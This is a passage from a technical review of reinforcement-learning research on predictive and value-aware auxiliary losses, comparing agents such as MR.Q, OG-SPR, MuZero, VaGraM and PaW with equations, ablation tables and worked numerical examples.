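On Gym, a unit is the score of TD3, an older agent. On the Control Suite, it is 1,000 points of return, and on Atari, it is the gap between random and human play.

Replacing the predictive losses with the value loss hurt performance on every benchmark. On the Control Suite, the drop was only 70 points out of 1,000 with images, compared with 190 with vectors. Li and colleagues had also found that augmentation alone was hard to beat on this suite with images.

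A badly designed predictive loss can be worse than none. On three of the four benchmarks, removing MR.Q's target encoder hurt performance more than removing the predictive losses altogether. Without the target encoder, the prediction target changes as the encoder trains, and gradients flow through the target. Tang and colleagues' theory predicts collapse under these conditions. MR.Q's value loss doesn't train the encoder, so it can't restore information the encoder has lost.

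MR.Q normally treats reward prediction as classification, with narrow bins near zero and wider ones for large rewards. Replacing this classification loss with squared error lowered the Atari score by 0.79, about as much as removing every predictive loss, but slightly raised the average Gym score.

Predicting observations can also help agents that don't plan. *NASDAQ* (2026) reports an ablation on five Gym tasks, where adding next-observation prediction raised the mean normalised score from 1.55 to 1.79. The Hopper score rose the most, from 1,700 to 2,856, while the half-cheetah score barely changed. Adding another loss for predicting short-term value left the mean almost unchanged at 1.78, but raised the humanoid score and lowered the Hopper score.

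### The same loss on different tasks

*Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* found mixed effects from self-prediction in REPPO, an agent that learns only from data its current policy has just collected.

The researchers suspect that the loss does harm where the reward signal is already clear and the direction of policy improvement is easy to estimate, because a second objective may then only interfere. They did not test this explanation directly, but one ablation offers some indirect support. Removing the loss had little effect on average when each update used 131,072 transitions, but hurt performance more when each used 32,768. With less data per update, the reward signal is noisier, so a second source of information may be more useful.

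DeepMDP, an older method, adds a latent-dynamics loss and a reward loss to a Q-learning agent called C51. Adding both losses improved on C51 in most of 60 Atari games. In an ablation, the latent-dynamics loss alone did as well as both together, but the reward loss alone sharply reduced performance in Seaquest.

This is surprising because reward prediction appears to be the proxy closest to the task. One possible reason, based on Rakelly and colleagues' theory, is that reward prediction can merge states that have the same immediate reward but different futures. But C51's own loss also trained the encoder and could have kept those states apart, so the ablation doesn't establish the cause. Seaquest was also unusual in the MinAtar tests, because adding TD learning to reconstruction made the agent worse in that game.

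When the two DeepMDP losses trained the encoder alone, every latent state collapsed to zero. The agent needed an added reconstruction loss just to match one with a random, untrained encoder. Latent prediction helped in DeepMDP when C51's loss kept the representation informative. MR.Q can train its encoder without the value loss, partly because it uses a target encoder.

### Adapters between prediction and value

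In *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined whether self-prediction constrains the representation too tightly. The encoder of their agent, OG-SPR, learns from the value loss and three auxiliary losses (five-step latent self-prediction, next-observation prediction and short-term value prediction), but not from the policy loss.

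OG-SPR also combines a latent state with an action, but adds two small linear layers, called adapters:

z = u₁(φ(o))

x = g(z, a)

ẑ′ = u₂(x)

Adapter u₁ produces the latent state z. The Q-function, the image decoder and the short-term value predictor all use x. Adapter u₂ turns x into a prediction of the next latent state, and the agent repeats the last two steps to look further ahead.

Without the adapters, x has to match the next latent state. Suppose the robot arm's reward includes a penalty for motor effort, and two commands lead to the same next state with different amounts of effort. If the self-prediction loss reached zero, both commands would have the same x, and the Q-function would assign them the same value. With u₂ in between, x can encode the effort in a direction that u₂ discards.

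Liu and colleagues trained OG-SPR from images on 28 Control Suite tasks, for 500,000 steps and with five seeds. The full agent's mean return was 626 out of 1,000, compared with 599 for MR.Q and 510 for DrQ-v2, a later version of DrQ that relies on augmentation alone. OG-SPR needed more computation, and training it on Cheetah Run took 14.2 hours, compared with 5.7 for DrQ-v2.

The team also reported scores relative to DrQ-v2:

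normalised score = (return − random return) / (DrQ-v2 return − random return)

A score of 1 equals DrQ-v2 and a score of 0 equals random behaviour. The two averages give different rankings:

| Version of OG-SPR | Mean return | Mean normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 626 | 5.05 |
| No next-observation prediction | 615 | 4.29 |
| No short-term value prediction | 613 | 4.60 |
| No self-prediction | 608 | 2.62 |
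| Only adapter u₂, as in MR.Q | 603 | 3.54 |
| Self-prediction without adapters | 597 | 3.73 |

Self-prediction without adapters is slightly worse than no self-prediction by mean return (597 against 608) but clearly better by normalised score (3.73 against 2.62). The full agent comes first on both measures, so the case for the adapters doesn't depend on which one is used. The claim that self-prediction without adapters harms the agent is supported only by mean return.

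### Why the two averages disagree

A few tasks produce the reversal:

| Task | DrQ-v2 | No self-prediction | Self-prediction without adapters | Full agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadruped Walk | 750 | 795 | 561 | 837 |
| Finger Turn Hard | 223 | 920 | 747 | 928 |
| Cheetah Run | 728 | 854 | 726 | 780 |
| Dog Stand | 43 | 240 | 401 | 357 |
| Humanoid Walk | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15 |

The version without adapters scored higher than the agent with no self-prediction on 16 of the 28 tasks, lower on 11 and the same on one. Many of these differences are too small to mean much with five seeds. But the drops were larger than the gains, and four tasks (the first three in the table and Quadruped Run) account for about 85% of the points lost.

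Normalising changes how much each point counts. If random behaviour scored zero, the 161 points gained on Dog Stand would add 161/43, or about 3.7, to that task's normalised score, while the 234 points lost on Quadruped Walk would subtract only 234/750, or about 0.3. The actual random scores change these figures somewhat, but the imbalance remains because DrQ-v2 hardly learns the dog tasks.

Both averages have some merit, but mean return gives little weight to hard tasks where every agent is still near zero, while the normalised mean can depend heavily on differences of a few points in those tasks. Such small early differences can still matter. On Humanoid Walk, OG-SPR scored 15 and MR.Q scored 3 after 500,000 steps, and after 2 million steps they scored 316 and 48.

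The reversal also appears in the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the task scores, so a few extreme tasks don't fully explain it. By this measure, the agent without self-prediction scored 704 in raw return and 1.26 after normalising, while the agent with direct self-prediction scored 676 and 1.39. A designer who cares about walking quadrupeds and one who cares about dogs could therefore reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the same experiment.

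The version without adapters might have done better with a smaller loss weight. The team chose a self-prediction weight of 5 by tuning on Quadruped Run and Dog Run, then used it for all 28 tasks, and they report no separate search for that version. The harm on Quadruped Walk could be what Jiang and colleagues call weak negative transfer, which a different weight would fix. Gradient-based safeguards are meant to make such adjustments during training.

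OG-SPR's advantage over other agents also shrank on Atari 100K, where its mean human-normalised score was 0.81, compared with 0.90 for MR.Q. Liu and colleagues had changed the agent only minimally to handle discrete actions, so a poor fit between the agent and the benchmark may partly explain the result.

### Better state recovery and lower returns

Liu and colleagues tested what self-prediction added to the representation by freezing the trained networks and fitting linear probes to recover the robot's true joint positions and velocities. They used four tasks, including Cheetah Run, which they chose because another version of the agent outperformed the full one there.

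| Task | Probe error, full agent | Probe error, no self-prediction | Return, full agent | Return, no self-prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog Trot | 0.80 | 0.98 | 105 | 62 |
| Humanoid Walk | 0.67 | 1.12 | 15 | 2 |
| Quadruped Walk | 0.57 | 1.85 | 837 | 795 |
| Cheetah Run | 0.035 | 3.73 | 780 | 854 |

Self-prediction made the current state easier to recover with a linear probe on all four tasks. On Cheetah Run, it cut the probe's error by a factor of about 100, yet the agent received less reward. The Q-function is nonlinear and may use information that a linear probe can't extract, or the task may not require every joint position and velocity that the probe measures.

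## Can a model be trained for decisions instead of accuracy?

Designers can train a model for decisions by letting the value function or the return determine which prediction errors matter. In experiments so far, this helps most when the model is too small to capture the whole environment or when the state has irrelevant parts. But early in training, value estimates are a poor guide to which errors matter, so most successful systems also train the model with latent self-prediction.

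### Four ways to connect the model and the policy

Wei and colleagues surveyed 46 papers that proposed solutions to objective mismatch and sorted them into four families.

Distribution correction keeps the likelihood loss but changes how much each recorded transition counts. A common weight is

w(s, a) = d_π(s, a) / d_old(s, a)

where d_π is how often the current policy visits a state and action, and d_old is how often they occur in the recorded data. If the policy visits them 5% of the time and they make up 1% of the data, the transition counts five times as much. Lambert and colleagues' weights required an expert trajectory, but an agent can estimate these from its own data. Some methods in this family also discourage the policy from behaving in ways that the model can't evaluate reliably.

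Control as inference assumes that the agent has succeeded and infers which behaviour would explain the success. The model and the policy are both part of this inference, so a single objective can train them together.

Value equivalence changes only the model's loss, to train the model to produce the right values instead of the right states. The policy then trains on the model in the usual way. This was the largest family of methods at the time of the survey.

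Differentiable planning makes the planner part of the network, so the gradient of the return, or of the TD error on real data, can pass through the planner into the model's weights. One such method, Optimal Model Design, trains the model to minimize the TD error of the resulting Q-function on real transitions. It outperformed likelihood training on cartpole and one simulated robot when the model's capacity was restricted or irrelevant dimensions were added to the state.

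### A loss on predicted values

An agent that plans with a value function uses the model's predictions of the next state only to compute that state's expected value. Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore argued that estimating all the transition probabilities by likelihood is overkill. Their value-aware loss measures the error in the expected value. If V is known, the loss for one state and action is

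L_V = ( E[V(s′)] − E[V(ŝ′)] )²

where s′ comes from the real environment and ŝ′ from the model.

In the earlier two-model example, Model 1 had the lower squared error but led the planner to the wrong action. If the value is x, the value-aware loss reverses the ranking:

| | Squared error | Value-aware error if V = x | Value-aware error if V = b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 (wrong about x) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
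| Model 2 (wrong about b) | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The last column shows that a wrong value function can make this loss favour the wrong model.

The true value function is unknown when training begins. The 2017 version deals with this by using the worst case over a set F of possible value functions:

L_F = max over V in F of ( E[V(s′)] − E[V(ŝ′)] )²

The worst-case loss favours Model 2 only if F leaves out functions that depend heavily on b. If F contains every function V = αx + βb with α² + β² = 1, Model 1's largest error is 4, at V = x, and Model 2's is 9, at V = b. The ranking is then the same as with squared error.

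A model with a high likelihood also has accurate values. If no value exceeds V_max in absolute value, the error in the expected value is at most V_max √(2 KL), where KL is the divergence between the true and predicted distributions. But a model can have a large divergence and no value error, for example if the value function V is the same in every state.

The maximisation over F is hard to compute. Farahmand (2018), in *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning*, avoided it by using the value functions that the planner actually produces. Value iteration, a standard planning method, repeats the update

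Q_{k+1}(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V_k(s′)]

where V_k(s) is the largest Q_k(s, a) over all actions. To compute Q_{k+1}, the model needs to give the right expectation only for V_k. The agent therefore alternates between two steps:

1. Fit the model by minimising the average of ( V_k(s′) − E[V_k(ŝ′)] )² over the recorded transitions.
2. Use the model to compute Q_{k+1}, and from it V_{k+1}.

As the value function changes, different model errors matter most. Farahmand proved that, for a fixed value function and with enough data, the model's value error approaches the lowest that any model in its class can achieve. This is useful when no model in the class is fully accurate. But the bound on the final policy's loss of return contains the factor 2γ/(1 − γ)², which is 19,800 for γ = 0.99, so the bound, like the simulation lemma, guarantees little unless the error is tiny.

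### How many models are good enough?

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, described which models a planner can use without any loss. For a policy π and a function v, the Bellman operator gives the expected reward plus the discounted value of v at the next state:

T_π v(s) = E[ r + γ v(s′) ]

Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same T_π v for every policy π and function v in those sets.

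Suppose that one action leads to state A, B or C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The function v is 0 in A, 1 in B and 2 in C, so its expected value is 0.7. A model with probabilities 0.3, 0.7 and 0 also gives 0.7, although it rules out C altogether. So does any model of the form

(0.3 + p, 0.7 − 2p, p), with p between 0 and 0.35

If we add a second function that is 1 in A and 0 elsewhere, its true expected value is 0.5. So p must be 0.2, which leaves only the true model.

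Each new function adds an equation that the model's probabilities must satisfy, unless it is a linear combination of earlier ones. With n states and known rewards, n linearly independent functions determine the probabilities. Adding policies can also rule out more models, because a policy that mixes several actions constrains only their average effect. One policy for each action is enough to constrain every action separately.

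The principle is therefore most useful when the agent needs only a few value functions. For example, if its value function is a weighted sum of fixed features, the model has to match only those features. As the sets of policies and functions grow to include every policy and function, the model has to be fully accurate.

Grimm and colleagues tested value equivalence on cartpole, a game of catch and navigation through four rooms. They limited the complexity of the transition models and trained them on data from random actions. Value-equivalent models generally led to better policies than models trained by likelihood, especially under the tightest limits. The team also proved that likelihood training can fail to find a value-equivalent model even when the model class contains one.

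### MuZero and self-prediction

DeepMind's MuZero, which plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, is the best-known system of this kind. Its transition network updates the latent state for each action in a recorded sequence. At every step k, the latent state has to predict three quantities:

L = Σ_k [ L_reward + L_value + L_policy ]

The reward target is the actual reward. The value target combines later rewards with a later value estimate, except in board games, where it is the final result. The policy target is based on how often MuZero's tree search tried each action. No loss term compares the latent state with an image or with the encoding of a future observation, so the model can leave out anything that doesn't affect these three predictions.

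Grimm and colleagues interpret MuZero's training as an approximate form of value equivalence. They suggest that MuZero may have outperformed earlier systems with similar losses because it trains on many action sequences and on several outputs at once.

EfficientZero, a 2021 successor to MuZero designed to learn Atari games from little data, added a latent self-prediction loss. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025), Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues explain that such a loss lets a model learn meaningful transitions before the value function is accurate, which is especially helpful when rewards are sparse. According to Wei and colleagues, TD-MPC2, which also uses self-prediction, substantially outperformed DreamerV3 across 104 continuous-control tasks with a single set of hyperparameters, though the two agents also choose actions differently.

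Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues (2023) made a more controlled comparison in *λ-models*. They started with an agent whose latent model learned from self-prediction and rewards, then added either MuZero's value loss or the iterative value-aware loss. They tested the three versions on running tasks for a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid, with eight seeds each. The value losses clearly helped only on the humanoid task, the hardest of the three, and did no harm on the others. With smaller models, MuZero's loss also consistently helped on the two easier tasks. The iterative loss helped there too, but its returns were unstable.

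Removing self-prediction hurt performance more. In *λ-models*, the iterative loss diverged completely on high-dimensional tasks without it. In the 2025 experiments, the loss remained stable, but the agent still needed self-prediction to make any real progress on humanoid tasks.

Adding self-prediction can also bring back some of the mismatch. A deterministic model trained with squared error learns to predict the average of the possible next latent states. Suppose the next latent state is +1 or −1 with equal probability and its value is V(z) = z². The average latent state is 0, which has a value of 0, but the expected value is 1. The value of the average state and the expected value always match only if V is a linear function of the latent state, plus a constant.

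A model trained only on values could predict +1 here and get the right answer, even though it can't represent both outcomes. Voelcker and colleagues proved that a deterministic model of this kind exists for one-step predictions in a stochastic environment, but not that training will find it. Their proof assumes that the value function, the encoder and the transitions are continuous and that the state space has no gaps.

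### When the value estimate is wrong

Early in training, the value function is often badly wrong, especially in states the agent has not visited. If an early estimate in the two-model example is V = b, the loss gives Model 1 an error of 0 and Model 2 an error of 9. The agent would then keep Model 1, which makes it choose the wrong action.

*Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Voelcker, Liao and colleagues, 2022) points out that the model can also lower the loss by predicting an unvisited state whose arbitrary value estimate happens to match the value of the real next state. When the value function changes, that prediction may suddenly have a huge error. Value functions can also have sharp ridges, which produce very large gradients and can make training diverge.

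Their method, VaGraM, evaluates the value function only at real next states. It uses the gradient there to estimate how much a small prediction error would change the value:

V(ŝ′) − V(s′) ≈ ∇V(s′) · (ŝ′ − s′)

Simply squaring this estimate would let errors in different dimensions cancel. With a gradient of (1, 2) and errors of (2, −1), for instance, the estimated change is 2 − 2 = 0. VaGraM therefore squares each dimension separately:

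L = Σ_j ( ∂V/∂s_j )² ( ŝ′_j − s′_j )²

In the same case, the loss is 4 + 4 = 8. This loss resembles ordinary squared error but gives more weight to dimensions the value is more sensitive to. In the two-model example with V = x, the gradient is (1, 0), so the loss is again 4 for Model 1 and 0 for Model 2.

The team added VaGraM to MBPO, an agent that trains partly on short sequences generated by its model, and tested it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. As they shrank the model, the likelihood version's performance fell quickly while VaGraM's remained stable. They then added irrelevant dimensions with their own nonlinear dynamics. Both versions got worse, but with 15 extra dimensions VaGraM could still keep the robot upright and move it forward a little, while the likelihood version did no better than a random policy. On the standard tasks, VaGraM performed about as well as MBPO, except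 on the four-legged Ant, where it did better.

VaGraM still depends on the value function, so if the value estimate is V = b, its weights are as wrong as those of the original loss. However, its predictions are less likely to jump to distant states, because any error along a dimension with a nonzero gradient adds to the loss.

Other results in the survey by Wei and colleagues suggest that the benefits of such losses don't always carry over to standard benchmarks. One method, which trains the model to give accurate policy gradients instead of values, did much better than likelihood training in a simple linear control problem with irrelevant dimensions. But it only matched likelihood training on simulated robots, with or without irrelevant dimensions. Transition Occupancy Matching, a distribution-correction method, significantly outperformed VaGraM in all but one of the environments tested.

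### A joint objective for the model and the policy

Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, trained the model and the policy on the same lower bound on the expected return. Let p(τ) be the probability of a trajectory τ in the real environment under the current policy, q(τ) its probability in the model, and R(τ) its return. If all rewards are positive, then

log E_p[R(τ)] ≥ E_q[ log R(τ) + log( p(τ) / q(τ) ) ]

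The ratio p/q penalises trajectories that are more likely in the model than in reality. A policy can't raise the bound simply by exploiting the model's mistakes, because those mistakes also reduce the ratio.

Suppose there are only two trajectories, with returns of 1 and 3, and each really has a probability of 0.5. The expected return is 2, and its logarithm is 0.69. A perfectly accurate model gives a bound of 0.55. The model that maximises the bound makes each trajectory's probability proportional to p(τ)R(τ), which gives 0.25 and 0.75. Its bound is

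0.25 × (log 1 + log 2) + 0.75 × (log 3 + log 0.67) = 0.69

The best model for this objective is therefore optimistic. It predicts an average return of 2.5, but the p/q term corrects for the overestimate. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that this optimism can help the agent explore.

Their algorithm splits the bound into a modified reward for each step:

r̃ = (1 − γ) log r + log( p(s′ | s, a) / q(s′ | s, a) ) − (1 − γ) log(1 − γ)

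The resulting lower bound holds for any model and any policy, though it is usually looser than in the two-trajectory example. The true transition probability p is unknown, so a classifier learns to distinguish real transitions from the model's. If C is the classifier's estimated probability that a transition is real, log(C/(1 − C)) approximates log(p/q). The policy maximises the modified reward in the model. The model learns to produce transitions that the classifier rates as real and that lead to high-value states.

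The guarantee requires a perfect classifier, and the practical algorithm departs from the theory in other ways. The algorithm matched earlier model-based agents overall and outperformed them on some tasks where exploration was difficult. Wei and colleagues report that it often beat MBPO and the model-free agent SAC by a large margin on robot tasks with sparse rewards and physical contact, such as opening a door. Its value estimates also remained stable, which suggests that the policy was not exploiting the model's errors.

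A later method, Aligned Latent Models, applies a similar bound to latent states. Its joint objective trains the model to predict the encoder's next output, so latent self-prediction doesn't have to be added separately.

Optimism is riskier when an agent learns from a fixed dataset, because it can't test the model's promising predictions. RAMBO, a method for this setting, trains the model to fit the data while lowering the value of the current policy in the model. This makes the model pessimistic where it has little data. In its developers' comparison on four simulated robot tasks, RAMBO had the best overall results.

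### Sparse rewards and new tasks

Value-aware losses have trouble with sparse rewards for the same reason the bisimulation distance does. While every observed reward is 0, a value function that fits the data is 0 everywhere, so the loss is the same for every model. Self-prediction still gives the model something to learn from.

A model trained for one reward may also fail on another. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maze with a single goal. If the shortest path from a state to the goal has length d, the state's value is γ^d. Two states at the same distance from the goal therefore have the same value, and a model can confuse them without any value error. If the goal moves closer to one of them, the same confusion can send the agent the wrong way.

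Training on more goals reduces this ambiguity. Letcher and colleagues studied agents that learn Q-functions for several goals without an explicit model. They kept an agent's Q-functions fixed and adjusted a transition model until it satisfied the Bellman equation for all of them. They proved that in a deterministic environment with finitely many states, one generic reward function is enough to recover the true transitions. In a stochastic environment with n states, n suitable reward functions are enough.

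In practice, a few goals were often enough to recover a model. The team recovered the transitions of a four-room maze almost perfectly from 1 goal when movement was deterministic, 4 when wind disturbed it and 20 when the agent could also be teleported. On Reacher, they trained an agent on four target positions and extracted a model from its Q-functions. Policies trained only in that model were nearly optimal at reaching target velocities, although the original agent's rewards had depended only on position.

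These results show how much information a set of value functions can contain, but they don't guarantee that a MuZero-style model trained on one reward will work for another. Under the value-equivalence principle, a model meant to support many future rewards must match more functions, so it can ignore less detail.

A new policy can cause similar trouble because it may visit states that the recorded data doesn't cover. Minimax Model Learning, another method in the survey, guards against this by considering the worst case over both the value function and the difference between the new policy and the old one. Like the original value-aware loss, it requires solving one optimisation problem inside another.

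### Miscalibrated losses in stochastic models

The original value-aware loss compares two expected values. In practice, an agent often draws one next state from the model, takes another from the recorded data and squares the difference between their values. Voelcker and colleagues proved in 2025 that this sampled loss is uncalibrated for stochastic models, meaning that the wrong model can minimize it even with unlimited data.

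Suppose the next state has a value of 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. The model gives the high-value state a probability of q. The expected sampled loss is

(q − 0.7)² + q(1 − q) + 0.21 = 0.7 − 0.4q

The first term is the error the designer wants to reduce, the second is the variance of the model's values, and the third is the variance of the real values. The correct model, with q = 0.7, has a loss of 0.42. A model that always predicts the high-value state has a lower loss, 0.30, because its values have no variance. Training therefore leads to q = 1 and an expected value that is too high.

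The remedy is to draw at least two states from the model, estimate the variance of their values and subtract it from the loss. The loss then becomes (q − 0.7)² + 0.21, which is lowest at q = 0.7.

MuZero's loss has another problem with stochastic models because it also trains the value function. Suppose a transition leads to a state worth 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise to a state worth 0. Even a perfect model may sample the first state when the real transition led to the second, so training pulls both values towards 0.7, the average target for each state. Subtracting the variance from the loss can't restore the separate values, so Voelcker and colleagues recommend using this corrected loss for the model and ordinary TD learning for the value function.

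In small random environments, the corrected loss gave the lowest value error except when transitions were almost deterministic. Across seven tasks with simulated humanoids and dogs, correcting the MuZero-style loss clearly improved performance for the humanoids but had less effect for the dogs. The correction also made less difference to the iterative loss, which trains only the model.

Deterministic models avoid the bias because their predictions have no variance. A deterministic model with the iterative loss did best overall on the humanoid tasks. Stochastic models did better on the dog tasks, even though the simulator is deterministic. Their noise may make it harder for the value function to exploit the model's errors.

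The bias may not explain all of MuZero's trouble with randomness. In *λ-models*, Voelcker and colleagues added noise to the actions in the humanoid running task. At the highest noise level, MuZero's loss did no better than self-prediction alone, while the iterative loss kept more of its advantage. They attributed the drop in MuZero's performance to a bias in stochastic environments. But they had written MuZero's loss for deterministic models, a case the 2025 analysis classes as calibrated even when the environment is stochastic.

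## How can a proxy loss be kept from overriding the reward?

A value-aware loss changes which model errors count. Designers can also keep an ordinary proxy loss and limit its influence by changing its gradient, weight or target. These remedies address different causes of harm. Much of the 2026 evidence for them comes from related settings, such as robots that copy demonstrations and language models that act as agents.

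### Gating and projecting gradients

The simplest safeguard is to drop the auxiliary loss whenever its gradient conflicts with that of the main, reward-driven loss. Du and colleagues proposed this rule in 2018, computing both gradients on the shared weights at each training step and adding the auxiliary one only if the cosine between them is not negative. In their one-parameter example, training on the sum of the two losses gets stuck at θ = 5. The rule drops the auxiliary gradient everywhere between 0 and 10, so θ continues to 10, the best value for the main loss. They proved that the rule converges to a local minimum of the main loss if the steps are small enough, but it may take longer than training on the main loss alone.

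In a test of the gate on 1,000 pairs of small grid worlds, a teacher agent learned in a world with rewards of 5 and 10. A student then learned in the same world without the rewards of 10, and an auxiliary loss trained it to copy the teacher. After 10,000 steps, the student earned slightly more than 1 point with the reward alone, 1 point with the plain sum of the two losses and 3 points with the gate. But the plain sum did better than the gate when the teacher was perfect for the student's task. Each cosine relied on a single noisy sample of the policy gradient, so the gate could mistakenly reject useful guidance from the teacher.

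A gate also discards the harmless part of a conflicting gradient. One-sided projection removes only the part that opposes the reward. If u is the reward-driven gradient and v the weighted auxiliary gradient, it replaces v with

v′ = v − (u · v / ‖u‖²) u   when u · v < 0

and otherwise leaves v alone. Suppose u = (1, 0) and v = (−2, 1). Their inner product is −2, so v′ = (−2, 1) + 2 × (1, 0) = (0, 1). The last column below gives the approximate fall in the reward-driven loss per unit of step size:

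| Rule | Combined gradient | Progress on the reward-driven loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Plain sum | (−1, 1) | −1 |
| Gate | (1, 0) | 1 |
| One-sided projection | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Two-sided projection | (0.2, 1.4) | 0.2 |

The plain sum makes the reward-driven loss worse. One-sided projection reduces that loss as much as training on the reward alone, and still allows some learning from the proxy. PCGrad (last row), a 2020 method for training on several equally important tasks, also removes the part of u that opposes v, which loses most of the progress on the reward.

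*Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) used one-sided projection to fine-tune robot policies. The policies were trained by imitation learning, so they copied demonstrations and received no reward. An auxiliary loss directed their attention towards the robot and the relevant objects, using masks from a network trained on human labels. Its gradient conflicted with the imitation gradient, triggering 11,152 projections in 20,000 steps. Without projection, the total loss spiked partway through training.

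The count alone is weak evidence of serious conflict, because the cosine stayed close to zero later in training, where noise would make it negative about half the time. The spike is better evidence, but it concerns the training loss, so it doesn't show how much projection improved the robot's success rate.

### Protecting the return from a smoothness loss

Ko, Goo and Hong (2026), in *DAMPER*, tested projection in reinforcement learning. Their auxiliary loss penalises the policy for choosing very different actions at consecutive steps, because jerky commands waste energy and wear out a robot's motors. DAMPER projects the smoothness gradient v and then controls its size:

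g = u + (m / ‖v‖) v′

The size m never exceeds ‖u‖, so a smoothness gradient larger than ‖u‖ shrinks. A setting between 0 and 1 determines how far a smaller one grows towards ‖u‖. In the example above, m is 1 and ‖v‖ is 2.24, so the combined gradient is (1, 0.45).

The team added DAMPER to TD3 and SAC on six control tasks, with five seeds each. Actions became smoother in all 12 combinations, but the mean return fell in seven of them, in some cases only slightly. An ablation with TD3 on three tasks shows what projection contributed:

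| Update rule | LunarLander return | Hopper return | Walker return |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 without a smoothness loss | 206 | 3,604 | 4,596 |
| DAMPER | 266 | 3,078 | 4,275 |
| Projection at every step, even without conflict | 207 | 3,050 | 3,525 |
| Resized gradient without projection | 264 | 317 | 3,575 |

On Hopper, the agent without projection had by far the smoothest actions of the three smoothed versions and earned almost no return. Projection prevented that failure, but the agent with projection still had a return 15% below that of plain TD3.

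For DAMPER, Ko and colleagues proved that a small enough step lowers the policy's loss when the Q-function and the batch are fixed. This doesn't guarantee that the return is protected, because the Q-function keeps changing during training and may be wrong. The smoothness loss can also shift the policy in directions that look harmless at one step but reduce reward later. Because the smoothness loss acts directly on the policy, the results don't show how well the same rule would protect a shared encoder.

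Limiting the size of the auxiliary gradient has a drawback when rewards are rare. *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (2026) uses a similar cap because the main gradient becomes small and noisy near a minimum, where a large auxiliary gradient would push the weights away. But an agent that has not yet found a reward may also have a tiny reward gradient. The cap would then shrink the proxy's gradient to almost nothing while the encoder has little else to learn from.

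Projection doesn't add capacity either. In the linear example with the wall and the block, it could shift a mixed latent towards the block, but the latent would then encode less of the background. Once the latent encoded only the background, the reward gradient would vanish and projection would have no effect.

Designers can also block an auxiliary gradient completely. In the robot model *Magic-W0* (2026), the losses for continuous actions and world prediction train separate parts of the network and never update the shared vision-language backbone. This prevents those losses from interfering with the backbone, but also from improving it.

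### Lowering the weight as reward rises

A proxy may help most before the agent can earn much reward. HarmonyDream sets its weights from the sizes of the losses, but a schedule can use the return instead. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, did this with PaW, which trains one language model both to choose actions and to predict the text that the environment returns. The loss for each group of attempts at a task is

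L = L_RL + λ L_pred, with λ = max(0, 1 − average return / maximum return)

Suppose the agent attempts a task eight times and earns a reward of 10 for each success. λ is 1 with no successes, 0.75 with two, and 0.125 with seven. The model predicts observations only during training, so the predictions add no computation when it is later used to choose actions.

Lu and colleagues also changed the prediction loss, because much of the text in an online shop is unpredictable. If the model gives the correct next token (a word or part of one) probability p, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss with respect to that token's score has size 1 − p. PaW's loss is 1 − p itself, whose gradient has size p(1 − p). For a token in a random product code with p = 0.001, the gradient is about 0.001 instead of 0.999. PaW also ignores tokens with a probability above 0.2, which it treats as learned well enough,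 and skips the quarter of transitions where the policy was most certain of its action.

Tests of PaW covered ALFWorld, a text environment with household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop, using two reinforcement-learning algorithms and two model sizes, with three seeds each. PaW beat reward training alone in all eight comparisons, by 1.0 to 9.1 percentage points. A different model, Llama 3.2 3B, gained the most. Its success rate on WebShop rose from 4.0% with the reward alone to 62.2% with PaW. With the reward alone, it rarely succeeded and so had little to learn from.

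The ablations used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task:

| Training | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 70.0% | 60.6% |
| PaW | 77.9% | 68.6% |
| PaW with λ fixed at 1 | 75.5% | 67.0% |
| PaW with cross-entropy | 68.5% | 57.2% |
| PaW with shuffled observations | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| PaW with random tokens as targets | 69.8% | 60.8% |

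The form of the loss mattered more than the schedule. With cross-entropy, the proxy made the agent worse than reward training alone, even with the schedule in place. The schedule added only 2.4 points on ALFWorld and 1.6 on WebShop over a fixed weight. PaW's success rate on ALFWorld had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across seeds. If the fixed-weight version varied as much, the difference between two three-seed averages would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the 2.4-point gain could be due to chance.

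Shuffling the observations removed most of the gain, which suggests that PaW benefits from learning what actions do. A difference in baselines may explain why this seems to contradict *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, where agents kept much of their improvement after training on the wrong observations. That study compared its agents with a model that had received no extra training, and even rewards chosen by coin flip raised single-attempt success on ALFWorld from 11.5% to 30.4%, compared with 37.3% for rewards based on correct predictions. Lu and colleagues' baseline had already learned from the task reward, so it already had the general benefits of practice.

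A return-based schedule mainly addresses differences in scale, and it needs a usable reward signal and a known maximum return. A low return leaves the proxy at full strength whether the agent needs more help or the proxy is causing the failure. If a reconstruction loss has made the encoder leave the block out of its representation, the robot arm keeps failing and the proxy's weight λ stays near 1.

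Other schedules depend on training time. *What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied robot policies that learn from demonstrations and also predict video. In scenes that differed from the training data, video prediction raised success from 78.0% to 81.2%. Adding two dynamics losses from the start lowered that figure by 4 points, but adding them only for the last fifth of training raised it to 83.2%. Magic-W0 instead reduces its auxiliary weights late in training, so the best schedule probably depends on the losses.

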